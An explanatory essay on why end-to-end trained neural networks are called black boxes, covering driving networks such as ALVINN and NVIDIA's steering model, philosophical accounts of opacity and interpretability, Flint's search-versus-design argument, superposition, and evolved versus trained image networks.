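# The black box critique of end-to-end deep learning, and what it means for a model to be interpretable

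## End-to-end training and the complaint against it

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units arranged in layers, with each layer taking its input from the one before. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit's output affects the next unit. Engineers start with arbitrary weights and run a training procedure that adjusts them using examples. In end-to-end training, this procedure adjusts every stage of the system at once to improve the final output, and nobody specifies what the intermediate stages should compute.

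Critics call a system trained end to end a black box because people cannot tell how it reaches its outputs, even if those outputs are good. They blame the training method. The complaint reflects a disagreement about what would make a model interpretable, that is, open to human understanding. Some researchers would settle for a true account of the mechanism, while others want the outputs tied to ideas that people already have.

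### Driving in stages and driving end to end

Engineers have built driving systems both with and without human-specified stages, so driving is a convenient case for comparing the two. Dean Pomerleau's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes the procedure behind almost every earlier system that steered outdoors by camera. The programmer decides which features of the image matter, writes detectors to find them, and writes a rule that turns their positions into a steering direction. VaMoRs, a German system of the 1980s, followed this procedure. Edge detectors looked for lane markings in small regions of the image, another routine fitted a curve to the points they found, and a control algorithm kept the vehicle in its lane. It processed 13 images a second and drove at up to 60 miles an hour on the Autobahn.

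If a system like VaMoRs leaves its lane, an engineer can check in turn whether the detectors found the markings, whether the curve fit them, and whether the steering was right for that curve. These checks are possible because a person decided in advance what each stage was for. The drawback is that the system works in a narrower range of conditions. Its edge detectors depend on visible edges, and Pomerleau pointed out that faded paint, cracked pavement and heavy shadow often hide them.

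In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a single network to steer a car directly from camera images. The network takes the image from one front-facing camera and outputs one number, the inverse of the turning radius (zero for straight ahead, negative for left, positive for right). The first of its nine layers rescales the image and stays fixed during training. The designers intended the next five, which slide small filters across the image, to extract features, and the last three to act as a controller. But they conceded that nobody can cleanly separate the two parts, because training adjusts these layers together. The network learned from fewer than a hundred hours of human driving. On a typical trip from their office in Holmdel, New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98 percent of the time, not counting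 lane changes and turns from one road to another.

Bojarski and colleagues argued for giving up the stages because engineers choose intermediate goals such as lane detection "for ease of human interpretation", and nothing guarantees that these goals are the best ones for driving. A network trained only to steer can settle on better ones. This is plausible, but they ran no comparison with a staged system and claimed only that better performance would come "eventually". Their argument does make the trade-off explicit, since it treats stages that people can read as a constraint that end-to-end training removes.

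A system built in stages can still use learning, though. Pomerleau described a network at the aerospace company Martin Marietta that learned only to sort patches of an image into dirt, grass, road and sky. To use it for driving, someone would still have had to program a model of what roads look like. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), a survey of the field, describes a halfway design by Chen and colleagues that first estimates a few quantities chosen by people, such as the distance to surrounding cars. End-to-end training in the strict sense has no such intermediate step.

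### One step of backpropagation

Backpropagation is the procedure that lets engineers train a middle stage without saying what it should do. The smallest network that has a middle consists of one input, x, and two weights. The first weight turns the input into a middle value, w1 × x. The second turns the middle value into the output, so that

output = w2 × w1 × x.

Let x = 2, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1. The middle value and the output are then both 1. Suppose the target, the right answer for this input, is 3.

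Training needs a measure of how wrong the output is, called the loss. NVIDIA's loss was the squared difference between the network's steering and the human driver's, averaged over examples. Here we use half the squared error, which only makes the arithmetic tidier, so the loss is ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2.

Backpropagation works backwards from the output to calculate each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which this loss changes as the weight changes. At the output, the rate is output minus target, 1 − 3 = −2, so a small rise in the output lowers the loss by about twice as much. The weight w2 multiplies a middle value of 1, so its gradient is −2 × 1 = −2. For w1, the calculation passes back through w2, which is 1, and then multiplies by the input, which is 2, giving a gradient of −2 × 1 × 2 = −4.

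Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and w1 has twice the effect. The training procedure then subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 goes up by 0.4 and w2 by 0.2.

| | Before the step | After the step | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | none |
| w2 | 1 | 1.2 | none |
| Middle value (w1 × x) | 1 | 1.8 | none |
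| Output (w2 × w1 × x) | 1 | 2.16 | 3 |

The loss has dropped from 2 to about 0.35, and more steps would bring it close to zero. Meanwhile, the middle value has gone from 1 to 1.8 because that helped bring the output nearer to 3. The training had no target for the middle value, so nothing in it ties that value to a quantity people could name. The middle stage of VaMoRs, by contrast, produced a lane curve, which an engineer could lay over the picture of the lane.

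Each unit in a real network adds up many weighted inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Without that function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Training repeats the step over many examples, but the targets are still only for the output.

### Pomerleau's bridge

Pomerleau had trained a network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer in this way a quarter of a century before NVIDIA did. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network with a grid of 30 by 32 camera pixels as input, five "hidden" units, and 30 output units that stand for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. It had fewer than 5,000 weights. A person drove the test van for about five minutes while backpropagation adjusted the weights to bring the network's steering closer to the person's. Because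 a competent driver stays near the middle of the road, the drive gave no examples of how to get back to it, so Pomerleau also shifted each image sideways in software and corrected the steering to match.

In the thesis, Pomerleau described a test in which he trained a network on two miles of a four-lane divided highway. The network then drove the vehicle on its own for about four miles, at a quiet time of day and on a stretch without guardrails. When the road reached a bridge, where concrete barriers replaced the roadside grass, the vehicle swerved dramatically and the safety driver had to intervene.

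The problem was visible in the network's weights. Those from the upper corners of the image were large, while the centre and bottom had little effect on the network's output. Throughout the training drive, the upper left corner had contained a dark triangle of grass, which grew larger the further left the vehicle was and the more it needed to steer right. The size of the triangle was therefore an excellent guide to steering on that drive. On test images with a guardrail in that corner instead of grass, the network's average steering error more than doubled.

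Pomerleau argued that a longer training drive would probably not have fixed this. Grass predicts the right steering over many miles and bridges are rare, so a procedure that lowers the total error will keep a cue that fails only on bridges. Adding random noise to the pixels, the standard remedy, made the networks worse because it hid the thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass intact. He fixed the problem by altering or inserting whole object-like regions, mostly towards the upper corners, three out of every four times a training image was shown. A network trained on these images relied mainly on the line at the left edge of the lane. It drove 21.2 miles on the same highway, over the same bridge, and stopped only when the width of the road changed.

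Pomerleau's later account, in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, differs slightly. In this version, dated to 1991, the vehicle is a Humvee on city streets, and he finds the cause only after extensive tests of how the network responds to various visual stimuli. The thesis was written closer to the events and is the better source for the details, but the explanation about the grass is the same in both.

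Both sides of the dispute can use this story. It illustrates the complaint in practice, because no one had programmed the network to steer by grass, and no one noticed that it did until the vehicle swerved. The steering error during training could not have revealed the problem, since the grass was a good cue on those two miles. Another ALVINN network failed in a similar way. It was trained on a dirt road with a ditch along the right side, and it swerved from edge to edge when Pomerleau turned the vehicle round and the ditch was on the left.

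Pomerleau did find the cause, however, and he repaired the system. He knew the objection that a neural network is of little use if nobody understands why it works, and a central claim of his thesis was that networks "are not just black boxes". He agreed that understanding matters, since it can point to the conditions under which a system is likely to fail. But his network was especially easy to interpret. The one in the bridge test had four hidden units, and because its input was a picture, he could also draw the weights into each unit as a picture. Even so, he called some of the weights in another ALVINN network "puzzling" and acknowledged that such diagrams gave only a coarse explanation.

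Networks have since grown a good deal. NVIDIA's steering network of 2016 had about 250,000 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). AlexNet, a network for labelling photographs, has over 60 million weights, according to the science magazine Nautilus. Nikkei Business Special's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit 2026 Event Report* (2026) lists 34 billion parameters for the driving model that NVIDIA announced in August 2026, which engineers compress to about 2 billion for use in a car. The approach has spread widely enough that carmakers, AI vendors, parts suppliers and an insurer all spoke at the summit, which was about bringing end-to-end driving to market. NVIDIA's design for the car also keeps a conventional system, and a further layer chooses in real time between the paths that the conventional and learned systems propose.

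### Two claims, and three things "principle" can mean

The complaint combines two claims that should be judged separately. One is that end-to-end training causes models to be opaque, meaning that a given person does not know or cannot grasp their relevant workings. There are several kinds of opacity, and a network may have one without another. Researchers can gather evidence on this claim by examining trained networks and checking whether systems built in other ways are any easier to understand. One argument for blaming the training is that it removes the usual way of diagnosing faults. The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora told Nautilus that designers ordinarily understand the components before they put them together, which lets them adjust the one that is at fault.

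The other claim is that a model is interpretable only if its outputs can be linked to principles that people hold. The physicist Vincenzo Innocente came close to this view when he told Scientific American that he was not satisfied with a machine that distinguishes cats from dogs, because a scientist wants to be able to say what the difference is. No experiment could establish this standard, because it depends on what people want from an explanation, and experts disagree about that. Nautilus reports that when speakers at a 2016 workshop on human interpretability tried to define the word, each panellist gave a different answer.

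Someone could accept that end-to-end training produces opaque models and still reject this standard, arguing that a true account of the mechanism is enough even if it matches nothing people believed before. In the grass example, once Pomerleau had read the weights, anyone could follow the rule that a bigger dark patch at the upper left means the vehicle has drifted left and should steer right. No driving instructor teaches that rule, but the geometry behind it is familiar. Whether the rule is linked to a principle that people hold depends on what a principle is, and people who write about interpretability use the word in at least three ways.

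It can mean a mathematical objective from which someone derives a network. For example, an engineer can write a formula that requires a code to rebuild an image as accurately as possible with as few active components as possible, then derive the network's layers as successive steps towards satisfying it. Bojarski and colleagues had a loss to minimise, but they chose their convolutional layers by trying different configurations rather than deriving them from it.

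More often a principle is a general idea by which people understand a subject, such as the idea that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Nautilus recounts how a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. The neural networks were the most accurate, but another method produced readable rules, one of which was to send pneumonia patients with asthma home. The rule reflected a real pattern in the records, because the hospital had always put such patients in intensive care, where they did very well. The team caught the danger because the rule contradicted something doctors know. Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who reported the case, thought the neural networks had certainly picked up the same pattern, where it would have been hard to see.

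Finally, a principle can be a norm that justifies a decision. The machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani pointed out to Scientific American that in many countries, a bank that refuses a loan is legally required to explain why. The applicant wants a reason that fairly justifies the refusal, such as a record of unpaid debts. A complete and correct description of how the network computed the score might not include such a reason, and a proof that the network's layers follow from a formula wouldn't either.

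## What "black box" means when every number can be read

In engineering, a black box is a device that people know only by its inputs and outputs. NVIDIA's 2016 steering network and its 2026 driving model are not black boxes in this sense, at least for the people who built them. The developers of a neural network can print every weight in it and record every intermediate result on the way to an output. This is true even when the network is too large for anyone to read in full. Someone reading one weight a second without a break would finish the 2016 network in under three days, but the 2026 model would take more than a thousand years.

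Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that a deep learning system is "not really a black box" but "a complex box" (transcript on openparliament.ca). His reason was that anyone can look at all the numbers it computes. Developers know the training objective, such as making the smallest possible error on a large set of examples, and can measure how often the finished system errs on new cases. They also know how it learns, because people designed that part. But nobody designs the details of what it learns, and Bengio said that working them out takes much more effort.

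He was more optimistic about single decisions, where he thought it "very easy" to find which inputs mattered most and how they influenced the answer. Methods for doing this exist. But *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a review of what philosophers have written about interpretability, reports a worry that explanations produced by a separate method after training are often unreliable.

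Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, defended programs against the same charge in 1976. Sudmann, in *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes their remark that programs are not black boxes, because people designed them and "can open them up and look inside". People can also look inside a trained network, but nobody chose most of the numbers in it.

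Looking inside a network may not help much. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer powerful enough to follow every molecule in a glass of water. Its output would be "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise temperature or turbulence in it. A printout of a network's weights poses the same difficulty. It is complete, but a reader could go through all of it without learning what they wanted to know.

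What the reader still lacks depends on the case. Consider three systems:

- **A secret loan formula.** A lender gives each applicant two points for every year at their current address, takes off five for every missed payment, and takes off three if they filled in the form after midnight. It tells nobody outside the company.
- **A published decision tree with a million nodes.** A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, in which each answer determines the next question and the last one leads to an output. This one also predicts who will repay a loan.
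- **A large language model with open weights.** The model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and its developer has put all the weights online for anyone to download.

People might call any of these a black box, but for different reasons.

### Who does not know, and why

Humphreys's definition of opacity, developed for computer simulations, has become the usual starting point. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are, roughly, the elements that bear on whether the person has good grounds to trust the result. Which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process, and sometimes on the person. One mathematician may think a step in a proof helps justify the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to include.

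Humphreys also defined a stronger form. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its relevant elements. He thought most processes in computational science are opaque to humans in this way, because no person or group could in practice work through all the steps.

On these definitions, the loan formula is transparent to the lender's staff and opaque to an applicant, though it would stop being opaque to the applicant if the lender published it. The language model is essentially opaque to everyone, because producing even one word takes billions of multiplications. The tree's handling of one applicant can be transparent to a person who finds the tree as a whole opaque. If the tree is evenly balanced, it has about half a million endpoints, but any one applicant passes through only about 19 questions to reach one. A loan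 officer could check that path by hand in a few minutes but could not keep the whole tree in mind.

The definition requires knowledge of *all* the relevant elements, so someone who has missed one is in the same category as someone who knows none. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues for treating opacity as a matter of degree, which seems right for a case like the tree. Humphreys himself noted that readers could construct a partial version of his definition.

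Humphreys's definition also depends on people, because a system can be opaque only to somebody. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers sometimes use "opacity" for a property of an AI system and sometimes for the situation of the people dealing with it. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that many processes in our own brains are inaccessible to us even when we can track what goes in and what comes out. If that is enough to make something a black box, we are black boxes to ourselves, and the complaint against neural networks needs to be about something more specific.

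Humphreys's definition leaves open why the person does not know. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three sources of opacity. A company or a state may keep the workings secret. The person may lack the technical training to read them. The workings may also be hard to follow because of their scale, since a learning procedure that adjusts very many variables at once does not follow steps that match human reasoning.

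These sources of opacity need different remedies. Disclosing the loan formula would make it fully understandable, since anyone who can add and subtract could then use it. The tree has already been disclosed, but its scale still makes it hard to understand. Language models are usually opaque for all three reasons. Most people can't read their code, experts who can read it still face the scale, and developers who release the weights often withhold the training data.

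Burrell accepted that someone could avoid the problem of scale by building a learning system simple enough to understand almost fully, but she doubted it would be very useful in practice. Pomerleau's ALVINN is a partial counterexample, though it had one narrow task and even he could not fully explain its weights.

### What an expert still does not know

A network's own developers find it opaque even though they have full access to it and the relevant training. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Kathleen Creel (2020) asks what such people might still be missing. She criticizes Humphreys for describing the computations as too fast for people to follow, since a computer can keep a record of what it did for people to read later. In her view, the problem is that reading the record might take longer than a human lifetime, and even a reader who finished might not understand how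 all the steps combine to produce the result.

Creel separates three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules a system uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and data used.

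Her examples from science show why someone might need each of them. Climate modellers often add patches that make a program work but have no basis in theory, and these make it hard to tell which algorithm the whole program follows. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey compared two standard software packages that were meant to compute the same thing and found coding errors that their field had not known about. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the code would not reveal this.

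The three systems come out differently:

| | Secret loan formula, for an applicant | Million-node tree | Open-weight language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | None until the lender discloses the formula | Partial: anyone can read each question, but nobody has a short summary of the whole | Very little: people know the learning algorithm but not the rule it produced |
| Structural transparency | None, though disclosure would make it trivial | Good: a short program asks one question after another | Partial: the code lists every operation, but not what each weight contributes |
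| Run transparency | Poor: the applicant cannot see what data the lender entered | Good, if the operator keeps the input | Good on one's own computer, poor when a company runs the model |

The entry on the language model's functional transparency is the most important one for the black box complaint. Creel points out that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, the learning algorithm and the one it produces. Engineers write the first and understand it well. For a small network, they could also trace every unit's response to a new image to predict how the network will classify it. But they still would not know why the network classifies images successfully or how much each unit contributes, which is the gap Bengio described to the committee.

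Creel argues that any of the three kinds can exist without the others. Access to an algorithm and its code, for example, would not show whether the data were sound. Courts in the United States have used scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If such a score counts prior arrests, and police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same conduct, then the bias is in the data, and a defendant could read the whole program without finding it.

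The philosopher Florian Boge draws a further distinction for deep learning, between two things people may not know about a network. One is how it works, in particular how training alters it in response to data. The other is what it has learned, meaning which features of the data its success depends on. Boge separates the two, arguing that researchers can investigate one without the other.

He takes an example from particle physics. In *What is the Machine Learning?* (2018), Chang and colleagues studied networks that separate the traces of a hypothetical new particle from ordinary background. They removed all information about one physical quantity at a time from simulated data and measured how much worse the networks did. For one version of the particle, a network could no longer tell the two apart once the researchers removed the mass. For another version, a network could still partly tell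 them apart until the researchers also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off, after which it was only guessing. The physicists had found out what the networks relied on without reading any weights. By contrast, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) studied how networks learn. They measured how the information in a network's layers changes during training, using arbitrary patterns of dots, and it did not matter what the dots stood for.

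Chang and colleagues had an advantage, though, because they had simulated the data and knew which quantities to try removing. Boge worries about real discoveries, where a network may succeed by using a feature that scientists don't yet have a concept for. His claim that this sort of ignorance is unique to deep learning is less convincing, because someone could read every question in the million-node tree and still be unable to say which broad patterns in the lending records make it accurate.

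### Following a rule and finding that it makes sense

Suppose the lender now publishes its formula, and applicants can easily compute their own scores. They may still not understand why filling in a form after midnight lowers their score by three points. None of the accounts so far quite covers this case, because the formula is neither hidden nor hard to follow.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, a law review article by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas (2018), distinguishes inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot follow them in practice. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot make sense of why the relationships in them hold. The published loan formula is not inscrutable, but its midnight penalty is nonintuitive. The tree could be inscrutable even if each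 of its questions made sense on its own. Each might concern something any banker would ask about, such as income or debts, but no one could follow all million nodes.

The language model is certainly inscrutable. People can judge whether it is also nonintuitive only for the parts of its rule that they manage to extract, because they have to know what a rule is before they can tell whether it makes sense. Making a model less inscrutable can therefore reveal nonintuitive rules, as happened with the asthma rule in the Pittsburgh pneumonia study.

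The two problems also need different remedies. A simpler model, or a good enough description of a complicated one, deals with inscrutability. A nonintuitive rule requires investigation outside the model. The Pittsburgh team could make sense of the asthma rule because they knew how the hospital treated asthma patients, information that was not in the model. Selbst and Barocas, who were particularly concerned with laws that require explanations, warned that describing a model's rules may not be enough for people to judge whether the rules are justified.

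Some of the disagreement about black boxes comes from confusing these two problems. Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, argued on the blog of Communications of the ACM that deep learning is a "white box" because we know exactly what it does, which is all number-crunching. She thought we find it mysterious because we expect its units to stand for features we would pick out ourselves, such as a dog's wet nose, and she saw no reason why they should. People once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and we would be astonished to find those in a network's nodes.

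This is a good explanation of why a network might be nonintuitive, and a useful warning against treating familiar concepts as the only possible ones. But the network is still inscrutable. Even someone who didn't expect it to detect noses would want to know what it responds to instead, and they couldn't learn that just from knowing that it is all arithmetic.

### Whether opacity prevents understanding of the world

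Scientists often use a model to understand something else, such as a disease. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to this is link uncertainty, not opacity. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Sullivan starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent people of two races. A coin stays where it is if at least 30 percent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest free square. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though no coin needed a majority of its own kind around it. People have since programmed the model in many languages, and you can learn from it without knowing which one was used. Sullivan calls this ignorance an implementation black box,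 and considers it harmless here. In 1971 the model lacked evidence that such preferences affect where real people live. Until some arrived two decades later, it showed only how segregation could come about.

Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy, another predicts diseases from medical records, and the third guesses from photographs of faces whether people are gay. Doctors have good evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer. But the face network's designers admitted that it used features such as grooming and the conventions of dating profiles, which provide no evidence about the biological origins of sexual orientation that they hoped to study. The mole network can therefore contribute to understanding while the face network cannot, and since both are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes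 that opacity does not explain this difference.

The comparison shows that link uncertainty matters, but it cannot show that opacity doesn't matter, because it never varies opacity while keeping the link fixed. Suppose the melanoma network had learned to detect the rulers that doctors place beside moles they already find suspicious. The evidence linking the appearance of moles to cancer would be as strong as ever, but it would have no bearing on the network's predictions, which would depend on the rulers. To establish the link for a particular model, someone has to know at least roughly what the model has learned.

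Sullivan accepts that understanding is very limited if people know only a model's inputs and outputs. To catch networks that use the wrong cues, she relies on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. So her claim, in Boge's terms, is only that scientists can do without much knowledge of how a network works if they have some idea of what it has learned. That condition is harder to meet if the maps are unreliable.

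Other philosophers think she concedes too little. Beisbart and Räz contrast her view with Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks's requirement that scientific understanding rest on intelligible means. Under that requirement, an opaque network might tell a doctor that a tumour is cancerous without adding anything to the science of tumours. In another article, *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), Beisbart and Räz reply to Sullivan directly, arguing that her claim holds for a weak sense of understanding but fails for explanatory understanding, which involves grasping why something happens. The melanoma case seems to support their argument. The network can pick out moles that need a biopsy, and might direct researchers to a visual pattern they had missed, but explaining why that pattern goes with cancer would take further research.

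Sullivan's point about evidence still applies to all three systems above. If the lender publishes its formula, people will understand it but still won't know why applicants who apply after midnight repay less often, or whether they really do. Someone who read the whole million-node tree would have the same question about each branch. The language model is further removed from the things it describes, because it was trained on texts. A researcher who hoped to learn about a disease from it would need evidence about patients, which a complete account of its weights would not provide.

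## The argument that end-to-end training produces opaque models

Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) gives one of the most detailed arguments that end-to-end training produces networks that even an expert with access to every weight cannot follow. Flint distinguishes two ways of engineering something. In design, people build a thing from materials they understand, as they do with bridges, web apps and air conditioners. In search, they specify a measure of success, and an automatic procedure tries many candidates and keeps the one that scores best. Training a neural network is a kind of search in which the loss is the measure of success and each step of backpropagation moves the weights to a slightly better candidate.

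Flint thinks that design alternates between construction, which is putting pieces together until something works, and factorization, which is reorganising the result into parts that each have a short description. For example, a programmer who has written a complicated routine for finding the lowest point of a curve can package it with a note on its inputs and outputs, so that anyone can use it without thinking about the details. According to Flint, search involves construction but not factorization.

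### Helpful stories and comprehensible artifacts

Flint defines a *helpful story* about an artifact as one that is simple and accurate. A simple story is easy for a human to understand, but not necessarily short. A set of linked database tables is complex, but people can picture it by analogy with things they know, while a ring in abstract algebra has a short definition that beginners struggle with. A story is accurate if someone can treat the artifact as though it were that simple without being harmed or surprised.

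An *abstraction layer* is an artifact together with a helpful story about it. A *comprehensible artifact* is an abstraction layer built from parts that are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of extra construction to join them. A car is a comprehensible artifact because the driver has a simple story about how to use it, the owner's manual gives a story about the engine, and engineers can keep dividing the car into smaller parts with their own stories. People have spent centuries trying to work out how trees function and haven't finished, so a tree is not a comprehensible artifact. A network that tells photographs of cats from those of dogs is an abstraction layer, because it has a helpful story (put a photograph in, get a label out), but it isn't a comprehensible artifact, because nobody knows how to divide it into parts with their own stories.

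Flint also suggests measuring how interpretable a model is to a particular person by the length of the model's shortest description in terms of concepts the person already has. On this measure, a model could become more interpretable without changing, if the person learned new concepts.

To show why comprehensibility matters, Flint picks a task that is very well suited to training. Suppose you need a program that sorts lists of integers, you have never seen a sorting algorithm, and a single mistake would kill many people. You could write the program yourself or train a network. You know exactly what a sorted list is, so you could generate as many training examples as you liked, all of them correct. Even if the trained network passed every test, Flint wouldn't trust it, because the tests must have had a longest list and a largest integer, and passing them would guarantee nothing about longer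 lists or larger integers. He would want to study the operations in each layer, watch what happened to individual integers, and write down fragments of a program for larger and larger pieces of the network until he could judge whether they formed a correct sorting algorithm.

One commenter on the essay replied that a network that had passed several million representative tests would be a better choice than a person sorting by hand, and that nobody should build a system in which one wrong output is catastrophic. Flint accepted that his example was unrealistic. He maintained, though, that some properties of an advanced AI system ought to hold at every step, and that testing alone cannot establish them. That exchange is about why people should want to understand a network. Why training should make this difficult is a separate matter, and Flint's argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

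1. Training adjusts a network only to improve its final output.
2. Among the networks that score well, few divide into parts that a person can grasp.
3. Nothing in the training procedure favours those few.
4. So a trained network is opaque by default.

Flint argues that readable networks are rare by comparing them with computer programs. If we went through every valid Python program, we would discard a great many tangled ones before finding one that a typical software company would accept. He expects readable networks to be similarly scarce, a "tiny manifold" (roughly, a thin slice) within the space of possible networks. Even if training started on that slice, each step would probably lead away from it. The search works by trial and error and doesn't have to stay on the slice, because a tangled network scores just as well as a tidy one with the same outputs.

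One weakness of the comparison with Python is that most valid programs are useless as well as tangled, and training gets rid of useless candidates. The argument holds only if readable networks are rare among those that *perform well*, which we can't infer from how rare they are among all possible networks. Flint also claims only that opacity is the default when a process doesn't "explicitly optimize for comprehensibility". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise describes what ordinary training produces as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

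### Why a correct output leaves the middle open

In the small network used earlier to illustrate backpropagation, only the output has a target. The input is 2, the target is 3, and the output is w2 × w1 × 2, so any pair of weights whose product is 1.5 gives the right answer.

| w1 | w2 | Middle value | Output | Change in output if w1 rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | +0.6 |
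| 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | +0.1 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −2 | 3 | −0.3 |

The loss is zero in every row, so it gives no grounds for preferring one row to another. The pair that training reaches depends on the starting weights. With w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1, as before, the middle value settles at about 2.2, but if we swap the two starting weights, it settles at about 2.7. Adding examples would not narrow the choice if the target is always 1.5 times the input, because the same pairs of weights would fit every example. We can therefore interpret a middle value of 2.2 only if we also know w2.

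The last column shows that networks with identical outputs can respond differently when someone alters their internals. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that many internal representations are indistinguishable from a network's outputs alone but can produce different behavior when someone intervenes.

The example supports the first premise by showing that a correct output doesn't guarantee any particular middle value. But these networks aren't opaque. In every row the middle value is the input times a constant, so anyone who understands one of the networks understands all of them. A trained network is hard to read only if its middle values are also tangled.

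### Three features on two neurons

Superposition is one way this could happen. A layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks trained to compress a list of features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct the list. This is possible because a feature can correspond to a direction, meaning a particular combination of activity across several neurons, instead of to a single neuron.

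Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features, A, B and C. If we plot the activity of the first neuron along one axis and the second along another, the three features can point in directions 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results. If only A is present, the activity is (1, 0), which gives readings of 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The layer then applies ReLU, a common nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero, so the final readings of 1, 0 and 0 are correct. If A and B are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and each of them reads only 0.5. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero. Researchers call this interference.

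*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the same toy model as two formulas:

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The first compresses the features f into the layer's activity x, and the second rebuilds them as f′. In our example, the columns of W are the three directions and b is zero. The interference appears in the matrix WᵀW, which has 1s on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else.

This arrangement works well for features that seldom occur together. If each neuron had its own feature, there would be no room for C, and the network would make larger errors on such data. Training to reduce the error can therefore push a network towards an arrangement that is harder to read. The third premise would then be an understatement, because training would favour less readable networks rather than merely fail to favour readable ones. The pressure could be considerable in large models. *On the Complexity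 of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) reports that they appear to use at least hundreds of millions of features, so a separate neuron for each would require a far bigger network.

Examining the two neurons one at a time would be confusing, because the first neuron has the same value for B as for C and also responds to A. But someone who knew the three directions could still read the features easily. Superposition makes neurons poor units for understanding a network, but other units might still be good ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* also cautions that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from its small models.

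### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that have the same outputs but came from different processes. One set came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images, each drawn by its own network, and picked one or more favourites. The site then randomly altered the networks behind those favourites to produce the next 15 images. The networks started small and occasionally gained new units and connections. Visitors could publish an image for others to continue from, and nobody had to aim for a particular picture.

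Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel draws the whole image, so the image is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Researchers can also record one hidden unit's activity at every pixel and view that as an image. A language model can't be examined this completely because it has far too many possible inputs.

Kumar and colleagues took three networks evolved on Picbreeder, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rewrote each one as a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation, because training had failed on the skull network's original, irregular wiring. Then they kept the layered architecture, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it to reproduce the image at 256 by 256 pixels, using 100,000 steps of gradient descent. The new images looked practically identical to the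 originals. The two networks in each pair differ only in their weights, and training could in principle have reached the evolved weights.

The networks have very different internal representations. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the evolved skull network and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained skull network, the two sides of the face do not become symmetric until the output layer, and the earlier layers contain a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns. The researchers also varied single weights. In the evolved networks, one weight controls how far the skull's mouth opens, another makes the skull wink, and another swings the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing a weight distorts the image in ways that have no obvious meaning. In the trained apple network, the weights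 that change the apple's size also change its stem.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles a single regularity, such as the shape shared by the two halves of the face, in disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that ought to be independent affect each other. They describe the evolved networks as close to the opposite ideal, a *unified factored representation*.

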